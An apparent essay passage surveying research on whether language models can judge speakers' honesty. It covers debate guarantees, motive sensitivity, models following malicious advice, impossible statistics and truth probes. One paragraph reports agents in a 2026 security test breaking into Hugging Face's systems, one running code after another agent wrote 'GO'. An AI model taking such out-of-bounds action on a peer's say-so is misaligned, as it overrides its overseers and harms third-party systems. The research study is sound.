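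However, the proof shows only that a small enough estimator exists, not how to build it. The proof improves the probabilities step by step by comparing them with the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find the estimator by some other method. The guarantee also assumes that the human judgments in the last round are correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors as a problem for future work. Three of the paper's six authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which used a different definition of stability.

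Perfect honesty is about as unstable as a claim can be, because "Everything this speaker ever says is true" fails if even one remark is false. If we break the claim into n remarks, ρ is n, and if the speaker never stops talking, no finite ρ is enough. A debate could help a judge decide whether a speaker is right most of the time, as with the drug studies. But the procedure errs on the side of rejecting unstable arguments, so a prover could lose an argument for perfect honesty even if the speaker were perfectly honest.

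### Do language models ask why someone is telling them something?

Language models already have to decide how far to believe what people and other models tell them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models take the speaker's motives into account. In one experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the numbers of blue and yellow circles in noisy images. Each model could then revise its own estimate after seeing either a number another player had given as advice or that player's actual answer, which the model had "spied". Both models moved further towards the other player's number when they had spied it, as people do. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed.

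In another experiment, 16 speakers recommended something in finance, real estate or medicine. The speakers combined four degrees of closeness to the listener with four sizes of payment for the recommendation. Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of an ideal listener, who assumes that the speaker tries to maximise

λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

Here λ is 1 for a completely altruistic speaker and 0 for a completely selfish one. The ideal listener infers from the recommendation what the option is probably worth. This is the standard Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence.

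Judgments from models that answered without extended reasoning correlated above 0.9 with people's and above 0.78 with the ideal listener's. Reasoning models were less reliable, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.72 with the ideal listener. When models judged products from 300 sponsored advertisements in YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2. Prompts that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives improved the results substantially, so the models seem to do worse partly because they don't account for motives when there is a lot else to read.

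Newer models have similar trouble when they act on advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among malicious websites, choose the best deal among online listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Without advice, they succeeded about 71% of the time on average. Another model, which had the right answer, then gave them suggestions. Helpful suggestions raised the success rate to about 91%, and harmful ones lowered it to about 31%.

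Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the advised actions from −1 to 1. Every model gave harmful advice a negative rating on average and helpful advice a positive one. So the models could usually tell that the advice was bad when asked, but they often followed it anyway. One procedure used these ratings to keep a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness and to decide when to listen. It brought performance under harmful advice back to roughly the level without advice, and kept most of the benefit of helpful advice.

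They give a real example from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure outside the test. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board, and the first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code.

### Noticing an impossible number and using it anyway

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found the same kind of gap in how models treat statistics. They showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure such as a company's customer retention rate. In some versions, one source disagreed with the others and supported its estimate with an impossible confidence interval, only 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400. For a retention rate of 75%, a correct interval would be about 3.5 points wide.

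They measured how much a model relied on this source with the formula

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the source's figure, and c is the average of the others. A score of 0 means the estimate matched the others' average, and 1 means it matched the source's figure. In one case, the others' figures for retention were about 82% and the source's was 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval was suspiciously narrow, then estimated 52–55%, for a score between 0.82 and 0.91.

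Across the experiment, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of the source's method increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. Yet when Pradhan and Goley showed the six models only the retention claim and asked for a statistical review, each identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. The models rarely spotted a subtler flaw in marketing data, so they may not have known what was wrong in that case.

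A checklist that named the exact statistical checks only partly closed the gap. Claude Opus 4.5's score for the source with impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28, but its score for a source with valid statistics also fell, from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley describe the effect of such prompts as blanket scepticism. That seems slightly too strong for Claude, since its reliance on the impossible statistics fell about twice as much as its reliance on the valid ones. The description does not fit Qwen 32B, which relied more on both sources when given the checklist.

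A model that is hard to mislead may also be hard to correct, and a good test has to measure both. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) describes a test in which the user argues for a wrong answer on questions the model got right, and for the right answer on questions it got wrong. Suppose one model switches to the user's answer 84% of the time when the user is right and 50% of the time when the user is wrong, while another switches 50% and 16% of the time. The second model is harder to mislead, but under the standard statistical model the paper uses, both are equally good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when the user argues for them, and the second just switches less readily.

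### Looking for truth inside a model

If a model's answers can't show whether it is honest, its internal workings might. A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, and a *probe* is a simple formula for estimating some property of the text from those numbers. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. The method doesn't need people to label any statements as true or false. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued in 2023 that researchers still had no working lie detector for language models.

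Part of the difficulty is that this requirement, like the minimal consistency in Demski's argument, is easy to meet. Suppose an evaluator always accepts exactly one of a statement and its negation. If there is a 70% chance that she accepts the statement, there is a 30% chance that she accepts the negation, and the two probabilities add up to 1. So a probe could meet the requirement perfectly by reading off what the evaluator would say instead of what the model believes.

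It also matters whether a probe works on subjects outside its training data. Pradhan and Goley trained probes on Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B to separate valid statistics from impossible ones, then tested them on other subjects. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model read a claim by itself, the average score was 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo. When it read the claim alongside three other sources, the averages fell to 0.52 and 0.56.

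Even the higher scores are less impressive than they look. A probe trained on public health data put the impossible customer retention claims where the valid ones should have been, and vice versa. Pradhan and Goley counted this as perfect separation because the two groups did not overlap. But a developer who had only that probe, and no labelled customer retention claims, would have trusted the impossible claims and rejected the valid ones.

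Another probe, for whether a source's method *sounded* appropriate, did carry over to new subjects even when the model was reading four sources, with scores of 0.83 and 0.92. This looks like a learned substitute that might worry Demski. Respectable methods and valid numbers probably go together in most of the text a model learns from, so a model could do well by recognising respectable methods without ever checking the numbers. But these probes concern statistical validity, and a model might still represent the truth of ordinary factual claims in a way that carries over between subjects.

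### A model that can say "she is always truthful"

There are good reasons to doubt that language models share Alice's inability to conceive of perfect honesty. Alice lacks the hypothesis because her initial set didn't include it, but a language model has no fixed set of hypotheses and doesn't learn by Bayes' rule. It can write "she is always truthful" and explain that this covers everything the speaker will ever say. It could probably also handle Demski's bet on what Carol would say about X, which doesn't require simulating her.

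Demski's impossibility argument doesn't apply directly to such a model either, because it concerns listeners whose probabilities obey the usual laws, and a language model's probabilities need not. The worry that a model can't represent what its developers intended therefore seems weak for honesty, since people have written about it at length. It may be more serious for ideas people have never put into words.

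A model that can state a belief may still not use it, like the phone that stores the sentence "Carol is perfectly honest". In the experiments on advice and on statistics, some models made sound judgments when asked but then often didn't act on them. Alice has nearly the reverse problem, since she acts sensibly on a belief that is too narrow. The models' problem may be easier to fix, because the procedure of Robinson and colleagues worked by asking them for judgments they could already make, whereas no question would have got Alice to consider a hypothesis she didn't have.

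But these experiments used sources that were biased, malicious or wrong, while perfect honesty is a hypothesis about a source that is always right. To test whether a model holds that hypothesis, researchers could show it a long record of Carol's correct answers and ask how likely it is that she is always right. They could then let the model give up points to see her answer to a question it can't answer itself, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose the model says 95%, and that otherwise Carol answers at random. Her answer is then worth 0.95 points, whether she gave it yesterday or will give it after another million questions. A model that gave up 0.95 points for yesterday's answer but only 0.10 for the later one would be reporting confidence in perfect honesty while acting as if Carol were honest only for a limited time. Developers couldn't fix this just by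 training the model on the same test, because it might learn which amounts they expected to see.
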